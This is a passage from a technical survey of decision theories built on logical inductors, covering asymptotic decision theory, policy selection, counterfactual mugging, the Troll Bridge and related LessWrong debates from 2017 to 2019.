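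The rule also leaves open which other rounds the agent should consider, and if the sequence contained only even digits, an agent following the rule would refuse. Demski nevertheless thought in 2017 that the approach had "the right flavor", because convergence to the best strategy in the limit seemed to him about as much as one could hope for under logical uncertainty. By the end of that year he preferred a different approach. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* recommends letting a briefly run inductor choose the policy, because this yields similar behaviour without placing the problem in an arbitrary sequence.

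## Choosing by expected payoff on the present round

Asymptotic decision theory is related to average decision theory and slightly older. An agent that uses it also has a finite list of strategies and treats its problem as one of an infinite sequence. It estimates what each strategy would earn on the present round and copies the move of the strategy with the highest estimate, without keeping running averages. One of the theory's inventors dates it to late 2016, some months after the first decision theory based on logical inductors. The fullest account available is *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a LessWrong post from September 2018.

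The theory offers a way around Garrabrant's first obstacle, which is that an agent does not observe the results of actions it does not take. It also does well against a predictor that the agent can simulate, where the standard inductor-based agent fails. But it does not make an agent pay Omega.

### Embedders and imitation

An embedder is a hypothesis about how the agent's payoff depends on its action. Formally, it is a sequence of functions F_1, F_2, …, where F_n takes an action on round n and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. F_n may use random bits, and it may take far too long to run for the agent to compute the payoff before deciding. In that case the agent relies on its inductor's estimate, E_n(F_n(a)), of the payoff from action a.

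Average decision theory needs a separate theory of counterfactuals to assign payoffs to other strategies. An embedder already has a slot for the agent, which we can fill with something else. The hard part is deciding where the slots are. In Newcomb's problem, one embedder replaces only the agent's choice with the new action and leaves the boxes as they were. Another also puts the new action into the predictor's forecast. Taking both boxes scores higher under the first embedder, and taking one box scores higher under the second.

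For a given embedder F, the agent looks through its list of strategies for the one with the highest estimated payoff and copies its move. We can call this procedure the imitator for F:

I_F(n) = B(n), for the strategy B that maximises E_n(F_n(B(n)))

In some versions of the theory, an embedder takes a whole agent, including its program, instead of an action. This difference matters in the dispute over the game of chicken.

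### The reality filter and the optimistic choice

An agent usually does not know which embedder describes its situation, so it tests each one in a finite list by putting itself into the slot. For an agent D with real payoff U_n, the test of an embedder F compares the estimates E_n(F_n(D(n))) and E_n(U_n). The resulting score R_F(n) is near 1 if the estimates agree and 0 if they differ by more than a tolerance δ_n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls this test the reality filter.

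The agent then chooses optimistically. It multiplies each embedder's score by the payoff that the embedder's own imitator would get under it, and acts on the embedder with the highest product:

D(n) = I_F(n), for the embedder F that maximises R_F(n) · E_n(F_n(I_F(n)))

The agent appears in its own definition, through R_F, but it doesn't have to run itself. The inductor can estimate the payoff of D(n) before the agent has computed D(n).

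For example, suppose that a lever yields a utility of 0.4 and a button yields 0.6, but one embedder assigns the lever 0.9. The agent pulls the lever because 0.9 is the highest estimate. It gets 0.4, and after enough rounds its inductor's expected value for the lever is 0.4. The embedder still assigns 0.9, so it fails the filter and the agent stops using it. Another embedder might correctly assign the lever 0.4 but undervalue the button at 0.3, and it passes the filter as long as the agent pulls the lever. But the true embedder also passes and assigns the button 0.6, so an optimistic agent uses the true embedder and presses the button.

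Optimism about embedders therefore takes the place of exploration in other theories. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* classed the theory as an exploration approach, but the 2018 account lists not needing exploration as one of its advantages. This optimism also deals with the trader who drives down the estimate for an untaken action, because the inductor can eventually check the value of F_n(10) whether or not the agent takes the 10.

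All this requires the true embedder to pass the filter. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* proves part of what is needed, assuming that an interval containing each round's payoff becomes available by the next round. If the payoffs come from running F on the agent's own moves, with fresh random bits each time, then E_n(F_n(D(n))) − E_n(U_n) tends to zero. Otherwise one estimate would exceed the other by some fixed amount infinitely often, and a trader could repeatedly sell the higher-priced quantity and buy the lower-priced one. By the law of large numbers, the payoffs of the two quantities would nearly cancel over many rounds, and the trader would keep the difference in price.

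However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The gap has to be smaller than the tolerance δ_n, which is also shrinking, so the true embedder fails the test if δ_n shrinks too quickly.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

"Agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has no more computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. In the 2018 version, the predictor simply reads its forecast from the agent's own inductor. The agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2. Whatever it does, it also gets $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the inductor gave to action 1:

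U_n = $1,000 · [D(n) = 2] + $1,000,000 · P_n(D(n) = 1)

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that reliably takes action 1 earns close to $1,000,000 a round, and one that reliably takes action 2 earns about $1,000.

An agent that learns from random trials ends up with the $1,000. The inductor cannot predict which rounds will be trials, so its forecast is the same whichever action a trial produces. Action 2 therefore earns $1,000 more whenever the agent compares the two actions. The agent takes action 2 more and more often, and the forecast for action 1 falls towards zero. Garrabrant describes the same outcome in a variant where the agent learns to take $10, even though it would get a large reward for being predicted to take $5.

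Suppose that an agent following asymptotic decision theory uses an embedder F that substitutes a strategy into both the forecast and the action. "Always take 1" then has a forecast of 1 and a payoff of $1,000,000, while "always take 2" has a forecast of 0 and a payoff of $1,000. The imitator for F copies "always take 1", the inductor learns this, and the agent receives nearly $1,000,000.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* claims this result only if the agent learns to use F, and a rival embedder can get in the way. Let p stand for P_n(D(n) = 1), the actual forecast, and let G be the embedder that leaves this forecast alone:

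G_n(a) = $1,000 · [a = 2] + $1,000,000 · p

G also passes the reality filter, because putting the agent into G gives the real payoff. The best action under G is always 2, with a payoff of $1,000,000 · p + $1,000. This is more than F's $1,000,000 if p is above 0.999. So if the agent becomes nearly certain that it will take action 1, it switches to G and takes action 2. That lowers p, and F looks better again. The agent should hover around p = 0.999 and average about $999,001 a round. It loses only $999 a round here, but the same instability causes larger losses in other games.

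The post's author also gives a 90 per cent chance that the theory succeeds in two related problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay afterwards. In XOR blackmail, a predictor demands money only if either a disaster has struck the agent or the agent will pay, but not both.

### The dispute over the game of chicken

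In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In the 2018 version, a driver who swerves gets 0.8, a driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves, and both get 0 if they crash. The dispute is about what happens when both drivers follow asymptotic decision theory.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, a 2017 post that abbreviates the theory's name as ADT, claims that the agent crashes into itself. It considers three embedders. All three put the chosen strategy in the place of player 1, but they differ in how they treat player 2. With the 2018 payoffs, the embedders score the two simplest strategies as follows.

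| Embedder | Player 2 | "Always straight" | "Always swerve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Uses the same strategy as player 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spoofer | Responds to player 1's actual strategy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Delusion | Thinks it faces an asymptotic decision theory agent, whoever player 1 is | The chance that player 2 swerves | 0.8 |

All three appear to match reality when the agent puts itself into the slot, so all three should pass the filter. The spoofer offers the highest payoff, because a driver who knows that the other will always go straight does best to swerve. The optimistic agent therefore uses the spoofer and goes straight. The other driver reasons the same way, so each acts as though it had the first move, and they crash.

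One possible diagnosis is that the agent wrongly assumes it can get another agent's payoff just by copying that agent's behaviour. Correcting that assumption would probably lose the agent the million it earns against the predictor, because it relies on the same assumption there. The post instead attributes the error to the reality filter. An embedder should have to match reality both when the agent puts in itself and when it puts in the strategy it finally selects. The spoofer would then fail, because it gives "always straight" a payoff of 1, while a driver who selects that strategy gets 0. A commenter wrote the condition as E(F(π)) = E(F(D)) = E(U), where π is the selected strategy, and thought it was necessary for sensible counterfactuals but was unsure that it was sufficient.

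*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* argues that the original agent does not crash. Suppose it settled on going straight. It would get 0 in every round, but the spoofer would keep predicting a payoff of 1, because player 2 in the spoofer has a single embedder, in which its opponent goes straight, so it swerves. The spoofer would therefore eventually fail the filter. The copy and delusion embedders both favour swerving when the other driver goes straight, so the agent would swerve, contradicting the assumption. On this account, the 2017 argument confused an agent that has one embedder with an agent that has all three.

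In the comments, one of the theory's inventors described a spoofer meant to survive this reply. It takes a whole program instead of an action, and player 2 uses only one embedder, in which player 2 faces whatever program the agent substitutes for player 1. The inventor argued that when the agent substitutes its own program, the payoff provably equals the real one, so the filter never excludes the embedder. When the agent substitutes a simple program that always goes straight, player 2 swerves. So the agent copies the simple program and crashes, even though the two programs make identical moves.

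The post's author replied that the original paper had a continuity condition, which requires an embedder to give nearly the same payoff to two agents whose outputs are nearly the same. The inventor agreed that this would exclude the new spoofer. Whether the agent crashes therefore depends on whether an embedder may distinguish two programs that behave alike. The 2018 definitions don't allow this, because an embedder receives only an action.

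Excluding the spoofer still leaves the delusion embedder, which causes similar trouble in other problems. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* says that an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself does not learn the embedder we would want, one in which the copy's move matches its own. An embedder that holds the copy's move fixed also passes the filter, and if the copy is cooperating, that embedder gives a higher payoff for defecting.

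### The failed optimality proof

The original paper contained a theorem that the imitator for F does at least as well under F as every strategy on its list. Stating it requires a definition of dominance. Strategy A dominates strategy B on F if

limsup (n → ∞) of (1/n) · Σ (F_i(B(i)) − F_i(A(i))) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over i = 1 to n. The limsup is the highest level to which a sequence keeps returning, so the definition requires that B's average lead over A eventually stays below any positive amount. This is a comparison of running averages, as in average decision theory. The agent never computes these averages, but they are the standard by which the theorem judges it.

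The theorem required the embedders to be continuous, each strategy on the list to converge to a single probability distribution over moves, and the payoffs to converge. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, most games did not meet these conditions, including the simple task of predicting a sequence of bits.

The theorem fails even where its conditions hold. In the original version, the imitator used a smoothed form of maximisation, which spreads probability over strategies with nearly equal scores. The proof wrongly assumed that a mixture of two strategies with equal payoffs must end up behaving like either one, when strategies with equal payoffs can behave differently.

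A matching game shows the error. The agent and its opponent each choose one of two moves, using the same probabilities, and the agent gets 1 if the moves match and 0 if they differ. Always choosing the first move earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. Smoothed maximisation treats these strategies equally and chooses each half the time. If the probability of the first move is q, the chance of a match is q² + (1 − q)², which is ½ when q = ½. So the agent earns, on average, half of what either strategy would have earned. The inventor who defended the theory in the comments at first doubted that the proof was wrong, then accepted that it was, but still thought that a similar proof might work.

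### A box problem that punishes one theory

Ordinary maximisation, which picks a single strategy each time, avoids the matching problem. It fails in another problem, which the forum user drnickbone designed to make whichever decision theory the reader prefers do badly. The agent may take one of two boxes. Omega works out which box that theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at $10.

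Suppose that Omega's target is the imitator for the embedder that describes this game. Omega runs the same calculation as the agent, so the money is never in the box that the agent takes. Let p be the probability that the inductor gives to the agent taking the shiny box. The estimated payoffs are:

- shiny box: $10 + $1,000 · (1 − p)
- blank box: $1,000 · p

The two boxes have equal expected payoffs when p = 0.505. If p were higher, the agent would take the blank box because it would look better, and p would fall. If p were lower, the agent would take the shiny box, and p would rise. The agent therefore ends up taking the shiny box in about 50.5 per cent of rounds, in a pattern that its own inductor cannot predict.

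At that point each box has an estimated value of $505, and the estimates are accurate. A strategy of always taking the blank box would find $1,000 in it 50.5 per cent of the time. But the agent itself gets only the $10 from the shiny box when it takes that box, an average of $5.05 a round. (*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives slightly different figures, 50.25 per cent, $502.50 and $5.025, which do not satisfy the indifference condition.) The agent therefore earns almost $500 a round less than it would by always taking the blank box, a strategy on its own list, so it does not dominate that strategy.

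The box problem seems unfair, and nobody expects a decision theory to do well against an opponent that is out to punish it. But the original paper called a problem fair if all agents that take the same action get the same payoff, and the box problem meets that test. Anyone who takes the blank box gets whatever is in the blank box. The 2018 post therefore proposes a different condition. An embedder F is regret-free if, for every embedder G,

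liminf (n → ∞) of E_n(F_n(I_F(n))) − E_n(F_n(I_G(n))) ≥ 0

The liminf is the lowest level a sequence keeps returning to. In a regret-free problem, an agent that optimises for the true situation does at least as well, by its own estimates, as it would have by optimising for an imaginary one. The box problem is not regret-free. If G is an imaginary world that always rewards taking the blank box, the imitator for G would average $505 in the real game, compared with $5.05 for the imitator for F.

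The condition is useful because, in a regret-free problem, the imitator expects to do at least as well as every strategy on its list. We can show this with the same trick, by imagining, for any strategy on the list, a world that rewards exactly the moves that strategy makes.

The box problem becomes regret-free if Omega predicts whoever is choosing, instead of one particular theory. The embedder then substitutes the action into Omega's prediction as well. Every agent gets $10 for taking the shiny box and nothing for taking the blank one.

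But the definition protects only the imitator. The post notes that some regret-free problems penalise an arbitrary rival theory but not the imitator, and those problems are just as unfair to the rival. The post also considers defining regret relative to whichever agent is being judged, but an ordinary game could then count as unfair to a very simple agent because that agent plays it badly.

### The conjecture of 2018

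With this condition in place, *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* conjectures that if every embedder on the agent's list is regret-free, then the agent dominates I_F on every embedder F whose filter score stays above some positive level. The agent would then lose nothing in the long run by having to learn which embedder is right. The author had tried both to prove and to disprove the conjecture, and suspected it was false.

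The attempted proof works when a single false embedder is ahead. Suppose F is the true embedder, and G passes the filter and infinitely often offers at least ε more than F does. The agent will use G in those rounds. A trader can then make four trades:

1. Sell a share in G_n(I_G(n)).
2. Buy a share in F_n(I_G(n)).
3. Buy a share in G_n(D(n)).
4. Sell a share in F_n(D(n)).

The last two trades roughly cancel in price, because both embedders pass the filter. The first two bring in at least ε, because G's estimate is ε higher than F_n(I_F(n)), which is at least F_n(I_G(n)) if F is regret-free. Since the agent uses G, its move D(n) is I_G(n), so the four shares are worth zero in total. The trader therefore keeps ε each time, which a logical inductor does not allow.

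The argument fails if several embedders are close to the lead and the trader cannot tell which of them the agent will use. The trader would then have to bet conditionally on the agent's choice, and the prices of those bets may differ from the prices the argument requires.

The attempted disproof takes advantage of this in a game of chicken between two identical agents. The agent has only the copy and delusion embedders, and it can also use a random number generator to swerve 90 per cent of the time. Under the copy embedder, a strategy that swerves with probability s earns

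0.8s + (1 − s)s = 1.8s − s²

which has its maximum of 0.81 at s = 0.9. If the agent always used the copy embedder, it would swerve 90 per cent of the time. But the delusion embedder holds the other driver's behaviour fixed, so it would then give going straight a payoff of 0.9, and the agent would switch to it. If the agent always used the delusion embedder, its payoff there would settle at 0.8, and it would switch back.

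The author found a stable mixture and was moderately sure that it was the only one. The agent uses the copy embedder in 90 per cent of rounds and the delusion embedder in the rest, and cannot predict which it will use. The other driver then swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the delusion embedder, going straight is therefore worth 0.81, swerving is worth 0.8, and randomising is worth 0.801. Both embedders offer 0.81, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But the other driver runs the same calculation and always uses the same embedder as the agent, so both go straight and crash in the 10 per cent of rounds when they use the delusion embedder. The agent's actual average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.081 less than it would get by always using the copy embedder.

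In September 2018 the author could not show that the delusion embedder was regret-free, which a counterexample to the conjecture requires. A month later, the same author's *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) concluded that chicken does refute the conjecture as stated. Going straight has the highest payoff of the three options under the delusion embedder, so an agent optimising for that embedder has no regret.

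The follow-up repairs the theory with an extra filter that compares two ways of evaluating an action. In causal decision theory, we put the action into an embedder. In evidential decision theory, we suppose that the agent itself has taken the action and work out what follows. In chicken, putting "straight" into the delusion embedder gives 0.81. If we instead put in the agent and suppose that it goes straight because it is using the delusion embedder, the other driver must be going straight too, and the payoff is 0. The filter excludes an embedder if the difference between the two values, multiplied by the probability that the agent will use the embedder, is above the tolerance. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the filter excludes the delusion embedder once the tolerance is below 0.081.

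Multiplying by the probability is necessary because an inductor's conditional estimates are unreliable for actions that the agent almost never takes. The multiplication also means that the agent can still use the delusion embedder occasionally, but in a smaller share of rounds as the tolerance shrinks.

Under the repaired theory, the agent provably does as well on average as the imitator for the true embedder, provided that the true embedder passes this filter and a stricter version of the reality filter, and that the inductor's estimates of the relevant payoffs are right on average in the long run. The theorem covers only a finite list of embedders, and the author could not guarantee that the true embedder would pass the filters at any given strictness. The required tolerance might shrink so slowly that no program could compute it.

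A commenter on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* questioned how much this achieves, knowing of no example in which the repaired agent does better than an ordinary agent that acts on its inductor's conditional estimates. Those estimates can be treated as an embedder that always passes both filters. Any other embedder that passes must agree with them about the action it recommends, so it can't offer more. The commenter also thought the imitator was a poor standard, because it can lose to other agents. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it takes both boxes if the predictor cannot foresee the agent's exploration.

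The predictor problem supports this criticism. Suppose again that the list contains F, which changes the forecast along with the action, and G, which leaves it alone. Under F, "always take 1" earns $1,000,000. But if the agent takes action 1 only with probability p, its payoff when it does is $1,000,000 · p. These two payoffs converge only as p approaches 1. There, G offers $1,000 more than F and leads the agent to take action 2. For intermediate values of p, F fails the new filter, and G again leads to action 2. With a small tolerance, then, the agent takes action 2 almost always and earns about $1,000. In this case the repair turns the theory into something like the ordinary inductor-based agent, which *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* warned in 2017 might happen.

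### Infinitely many embedders, and choices that affect later rounds

The theory needs a finite list of embedders because an optimistic agent can otherwise repeat a bad action forever. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives the example of a button that delivers an electric shock whenever the agent presses it. One embedder predicts a reward on every press. Another predicts one shock and then rewards, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on without end. After a thousand shocks, the embedder that predicts exactly a thousand still fits the history and predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. With a finite list, the agent would eventually run out of such embedders and stop.

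A commenter suggested penalising more complex embedders, as some algorithms do for gambling problems with infinitely many options. A promised reward after a thousand shocks would then count for less than one after a single shock, and at some point leaving the button alone would look better. Nobody in the discussion worked this out. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* considers adding embedders gradually. It finds that if the agent adds one each round, the tolerances must shrink faster than 1/n for the proof to work, but the faster they shrink, the harder it is for the true embedder to pass.

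The theory also optimises each choice separately, so it handles sequences of connected choices badly. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the opaque box depend on the previous round's choice, an agent that considers only the present round takes both boxes every time. It averages $1,000 per round, while an agent using average decision theory averages $1 million.

### Why the agent refuses to pay Omega

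These repairs don't change what the agent does in counterfactual mugging. By the time Omega asks for $100, the agent may already know from its inductor that the digit of pi is even. Refusing then has the higher estimated payoff on this round, so the agent copies a strategy that refuses. If Omega's payments depend on what the agent would do after verifying an even digit, the agent also gets nothing in the odd rounds. It never weighs the loss in even rounds against the gain in odd rounds, as it would if it compared average payoffs.

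Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem shows that a better list of strategies would not help. Suppose that embedders accept whole strategies, and that the list includes the best one, which takes the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1. When the bit is 1, as it is in half the rounds, copying this strategy does not lower the round's payoff, so the agent copies it and takes the 10. When the bit is 0, "always take 10" earns more on that round, so the agent copies that one instead. It therefore takes the 10 in every round and never gets the bonus.

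The inventor who took part in the 2018 discussion suggested, as a remedy, that the agent use a little computing power to select a strategy and more to carry it out. If the agent selects its strategy before it can compute the digit, it selects "pay" and keeps to it once it learns the digit. The inventor found this somewhat unsatisfying because there is no standard way to decide how much less computing power the selection should get.

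## Choosing a policy from an earlier and less informed state of belief

In policy selection, the agent chooses a policy before it has learned the digit that Omega is betting on. It runs its inductor briefly and uses those rough beliefs to choose the policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy in using the better beliefs. Demski described this scheme in December 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Although he preferred it to average decision theory, he called it a "dirty trick" that gives no insight.

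### Exploration that others can foresee

The idea came from a difficulty with exploration in Newcomb's problem. An agent that explores at random learns only what an action leads to when nobody expects it. *Predictable Exploration*, a slightly earlier LessWrong post, suggests exploring in a way that other agents can predict.

This raises two difficulties. If the agent's own inductor can also predict the exploration, its estimates for the actions the agent won't take are unreliable again. Predictable actions are also easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one player tries cooperating in a predictable way, the other will defect, and the first will learn to defect too.

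The post addresses the second difficulty by exploring over policies instead of actions. One such policy, "NicerBot", cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the chance that the other player will cooperate. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, so the agent may learn that the policy is beneficial. The post acknowledges, however, that simple inductor-based agents would defect against NicerBot anyway, and that a shrewd opponent might hold out for an even more generous policy.

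Choosing the policy with an inductor that has run only briefly resolves the first difficulty, because the exploration can be unpredictable to that inductor and still be predictable to anyone who runs one for longer.

### The construction

On round n, the agent has time to run its inductor to day n. Policy selection uses a function f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. Let m = f(n), and let Π_n be a set of policies. Each policy is a program that reads all the inductor's day-n prices, P_n, and outputs an action. The agent does the following:

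1. It runs the inductor to day m and finds the policy p in Π_n that maximises E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).
2. On an exploration round, it replaces this policy with a random one from Π_n.
3. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives P_n to the policy, and takes the action that the policy outputs.

The estimate in step 1 is an ordinary conditional expectation, so the agent does not need the system of logical counterfactuals that average decision theory assumes. It concerns an unspecified round x because n may be too long a number for the early inductor to have prices for sentences that mention it. The inductor uses only the fact that f(x) = m. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down and m is 10, x could be any round from 1,024 to 2,047. This vagueness should do little harm, because the policy later reads prices for sentences about the actual n. (Demski also assumes an inductor that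 even exponential-time traders cannot exploit, so that its early beliefs about such sentences are good.)

Exploration has to be unpredictable on day m. Demski achieves this with sentences that refer to their own prices. For example, the agent could explore whenever a certain sentence is true, where the sentence is true exactly if its day-m price is below 1 per cent. Traders would sell if the price were clearly above 1 per cent, because the sentence would then be false, and buy if it were clearly below, because the sentence would then be true. The price therefore settles near 1 per cent, and the early inductor cannot tell which rounds will be exploration rounds. This exploration eventually gives the agent correct beliefs about what each policy earns, so it escapes the $5 trap in Garrabrant's first obstacle.

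The set Π_n must grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must not grow too fast. Suppose the agent adds a thousand policies at once, each worth 0.5, and the inductor's estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be close to 0.6, so the agent will choose that policy because of an error in its estimate. This would keep happening with each new batch, even though the estimate for any one policy converges to its true value.

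Slow growth prevents this because it lets a trader profit from the pattern. If the winning policies are always overestimated by about δ, the trader finds every policy whose estimate is within some smaller amount ε of the highest, and bets that all of them are overestimated. The set has to grow slowly enough for the trader to do this in the time available on day m. Demski thought it "quite likely" that a suitable rate exists but did not work it out.

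An early inductor that can choose any program might choose one that ignores P_n and computes its own beliefs. Policy selection would then amount to little more than letting the agent build whatever successor it likes. Demski replies that most of the useful policies are short and rely on P_n for their reasoning. One such policy takes the action with the highest expected utility under P_n.

### What must still be unknown on day f(n)

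In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the digit must be too hard for the inductor to compute by day f(n), so that the inductor chooses a policy of paying. The agent follows this policy on day n, even though it knows by then that the digit is even. Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem should work the same way if the inductor learns the bit only after day f(n). The policy can read the bit from P_n, so the early inductor can choose "take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1".

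In the problem where the agent can simulate the predictor, the forecast must still be unknown. Demski's predictor runs its inductor to day g(n), which is less than n, so by day n the agent can see exactly what it forecast. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce the calculation that selects the policy, and it responds to whatever policy the agent selects. Suppose that it fills the opaque box in proportion to its belief that the agent will take only that box. A policy of doing so with probability q then earns

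$1,000,000 · q + $1,000 · (1 − q)

This is highest when q = 1, so the agent always takes one box. If the predictor instead puts in the full million whenever q is at least 95 per cent, the best policy takes both boxes in just under 5 per cent of cases and earns almost $50 more.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that relies only on proofs cannot easily do the same. It would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions. A logical inductor can come to trust a stronger reasoner without such a check, so there probably is a suitable time for it to decide.

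In XOR blackmail, the agent needs to choose before it knows whether it has received a letter. The predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that chooses after reading the letter may pay, because paying would mean that no disaster has struck. Suppose the disaster has a 1 per cent chance and costs $1 million, and the letter demands $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when disaster has struck, and loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter only when there has been no disaster, and loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 in payments on top of the same $10,000. The policy has no effect on the chance of disaster, so the early inductor chooses to refuse.

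Sometimes even the earliest state of belief is too informed. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. Under policy selection, the agent plants if the inductor's beliefs on day f(n) leave open whether the agent exists. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's sensory data, it can infer that the agent exists before the agent chooses a policy, and the agent then has no reason to plant.

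### The Troll Bridge

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also describes a problem that the method probably fails to solve. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses on an exploration round. The agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely and 0 if the bridge blows up. The best policy is to cross on every ordinary round.

An agent that starts out believing that crossing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores. The bridge then blows up every time, which seems to confirm the belief. Demski argues that an agent that starts out believing crossing is safe will also end up refusing to cross.

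His argument uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses on round n, it gets 0". For large enough n, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the inductor's deductive process has proved S by day f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or the policy it selected tells it to cross.
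3. The selected policy would not tell it to cross. The inductor has a proof that crossing yields 0, and staying yields 5.
4. So the agent must be exploring, which means that the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that S is true if the deductive process has proved it.
6. The deductive process can itself go through this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.
7. The early inductor now expects 0 from crossing, and the agent stays put except when it explores.

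S turns out to be true, but only because the agent believes it. A slower-growing f would only delay this outcome, because the early inductor eventually runs long enough to find the proof if f(n) keeps growing.

Demski wrote that he had not checked the proof sketch in detail. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano said he did not believe the argument and was wary of its use of "sufficiently large" and of Löb's theorem. He suggested examining what happens if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth wants the agent to cross. Demski answered that this trader would be ruined at once if prices jump to 100 per cent as soon as a sentence has a proof, but he could see how the proof might fail if prices only rise quickly. Both ended up wanting a more careful check, so the failure remains a plausible conjecture.

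### How early the choice should be

The main objection to policy selection is that nothing principled determines f. If f(n) is too small, an inductor with wild beliefs chooses the policy. If it is too large, the inductor already knows what the agent is supposed to ignore. How quickly f grows makes an enormous difference:

| f(n) | Day of the inductor that chooses on round 1,000,000 | First round on which the day-100 inductor chooses |
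|---|---|---|
| √n | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| log₂ n | about 20 | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |
| log₂ log₂ n | about 4 | 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ |

On round 1,000,000, an agent using the square root refuses to pay Omega if its inductor can compute the digit within 1,000 days. With the logarithm, the agent pays unless its inductor can compute the digit within 20 days. But if the inductor needs 100 days to form sensible beliefs, an agent using the logarithm has to wait about 10³⁰ rounds before it can use those beliefs to choose its policy.

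Demski accepted this as a real trade-off. He wrote that to pay Omega over digits that are easier to compute, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". In his view, the defect was that policy selection gives no guidance about where to strike the balance. Average decision theory has no f to choose, but it needs a sequence of problems instead.

Richard Ngo later asked why the agent should not add another layer. The inductor from day f(f(n)) could decide how to use the one from day f(n), which would then decide how to use P_n. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but also give the first choice to an even sillier inductor. If f is the logarithm, that inductor would have run for about 4 days on round 1,000,000. Soto thought no general solution was possible, because an agent could set f correctly only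 if it already knew which information it wanted to ignore, and finding that out would take long thought or luck. Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about what an agent should ignore.

Another weakness is that the agent cannot reconsider its policy, because the early inductor locks it in. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski thought one could probably prove some result showing that the selected policy would not choose to replace itself. But he would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, and he doubted that this approach could produce one.

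He was more pessimistic by June 2019, when he wrote *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at short times. The early inductor could safely put off its choice if it could at least estimate how poor its beliefs were, but logical induction doesn't guarantee that either.

The post is mainly about what happens when several updateless agents meet. An updateless agent does well against ordinary agents because it commits first and they have to respond. Two updateless agents both try to commit first, and Demski described the result as a race to make the least informed decision. Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an action, and has less time to do it. He suspected that agents can settle on a good joint outcome only by learning from repeated play, real or imagined. Even then, repeated games have many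 equilibria, some of them very bad. He presented all this as intuition and "far from a proof of anything". He tentatively suggested that an agent should learn to behave updatelessly, without starting from a fixed prior.

### Letting the question set the thinking time

UDT1.01, a later version of updateless decision theory, offers one way to decide how much of its knowledge an agent should ignore. The agent uses its earlier beliefs to answer each question, but it may think for a time proportional to the question's length. A digit of pi a thousand times further out takes only three more characters to specify, so the agent gets little extra time, still can't compute the digit, and pays Omega. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell as soon as it has read the number, so it refuses to pay.

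This fits the intuition that an agent should not pay when the question is about a fact as obvious as 1 = 1, but it also makes the agent's decision depend on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega spends months specifying the billionth digit as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + …th", the agent has time to compute the digit and refuses to pay.

The proposal needs an inductor whose early beliefs can be used to answer any later question. An ordinary inductor cannot provide this, because its traders can base a bet on the price of any sentence, so it has to work out all its prices together. A sketch of an alternative inductor for UDT1.01 lets traders look only at sentences no longer than the one they bet on, with limited exceptions, so each price depends on finitely many others. But this restriction blocks an argument meant to show that the agent would want to follow UDT1.01, and the inductor's early beliefs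 about extremely long sentences remain worthless. The sketch leaves both problems unsolved.

### When an updateless agent would keep its own design

Part of the appeal of updateless agents is that they should have no reason to rewrite themselves, since they already do what they would have committed to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give what they call mathematical sketches of proofs of this claim. The sketches all concern an agent with an ordinary prior rather than a logical inductor.

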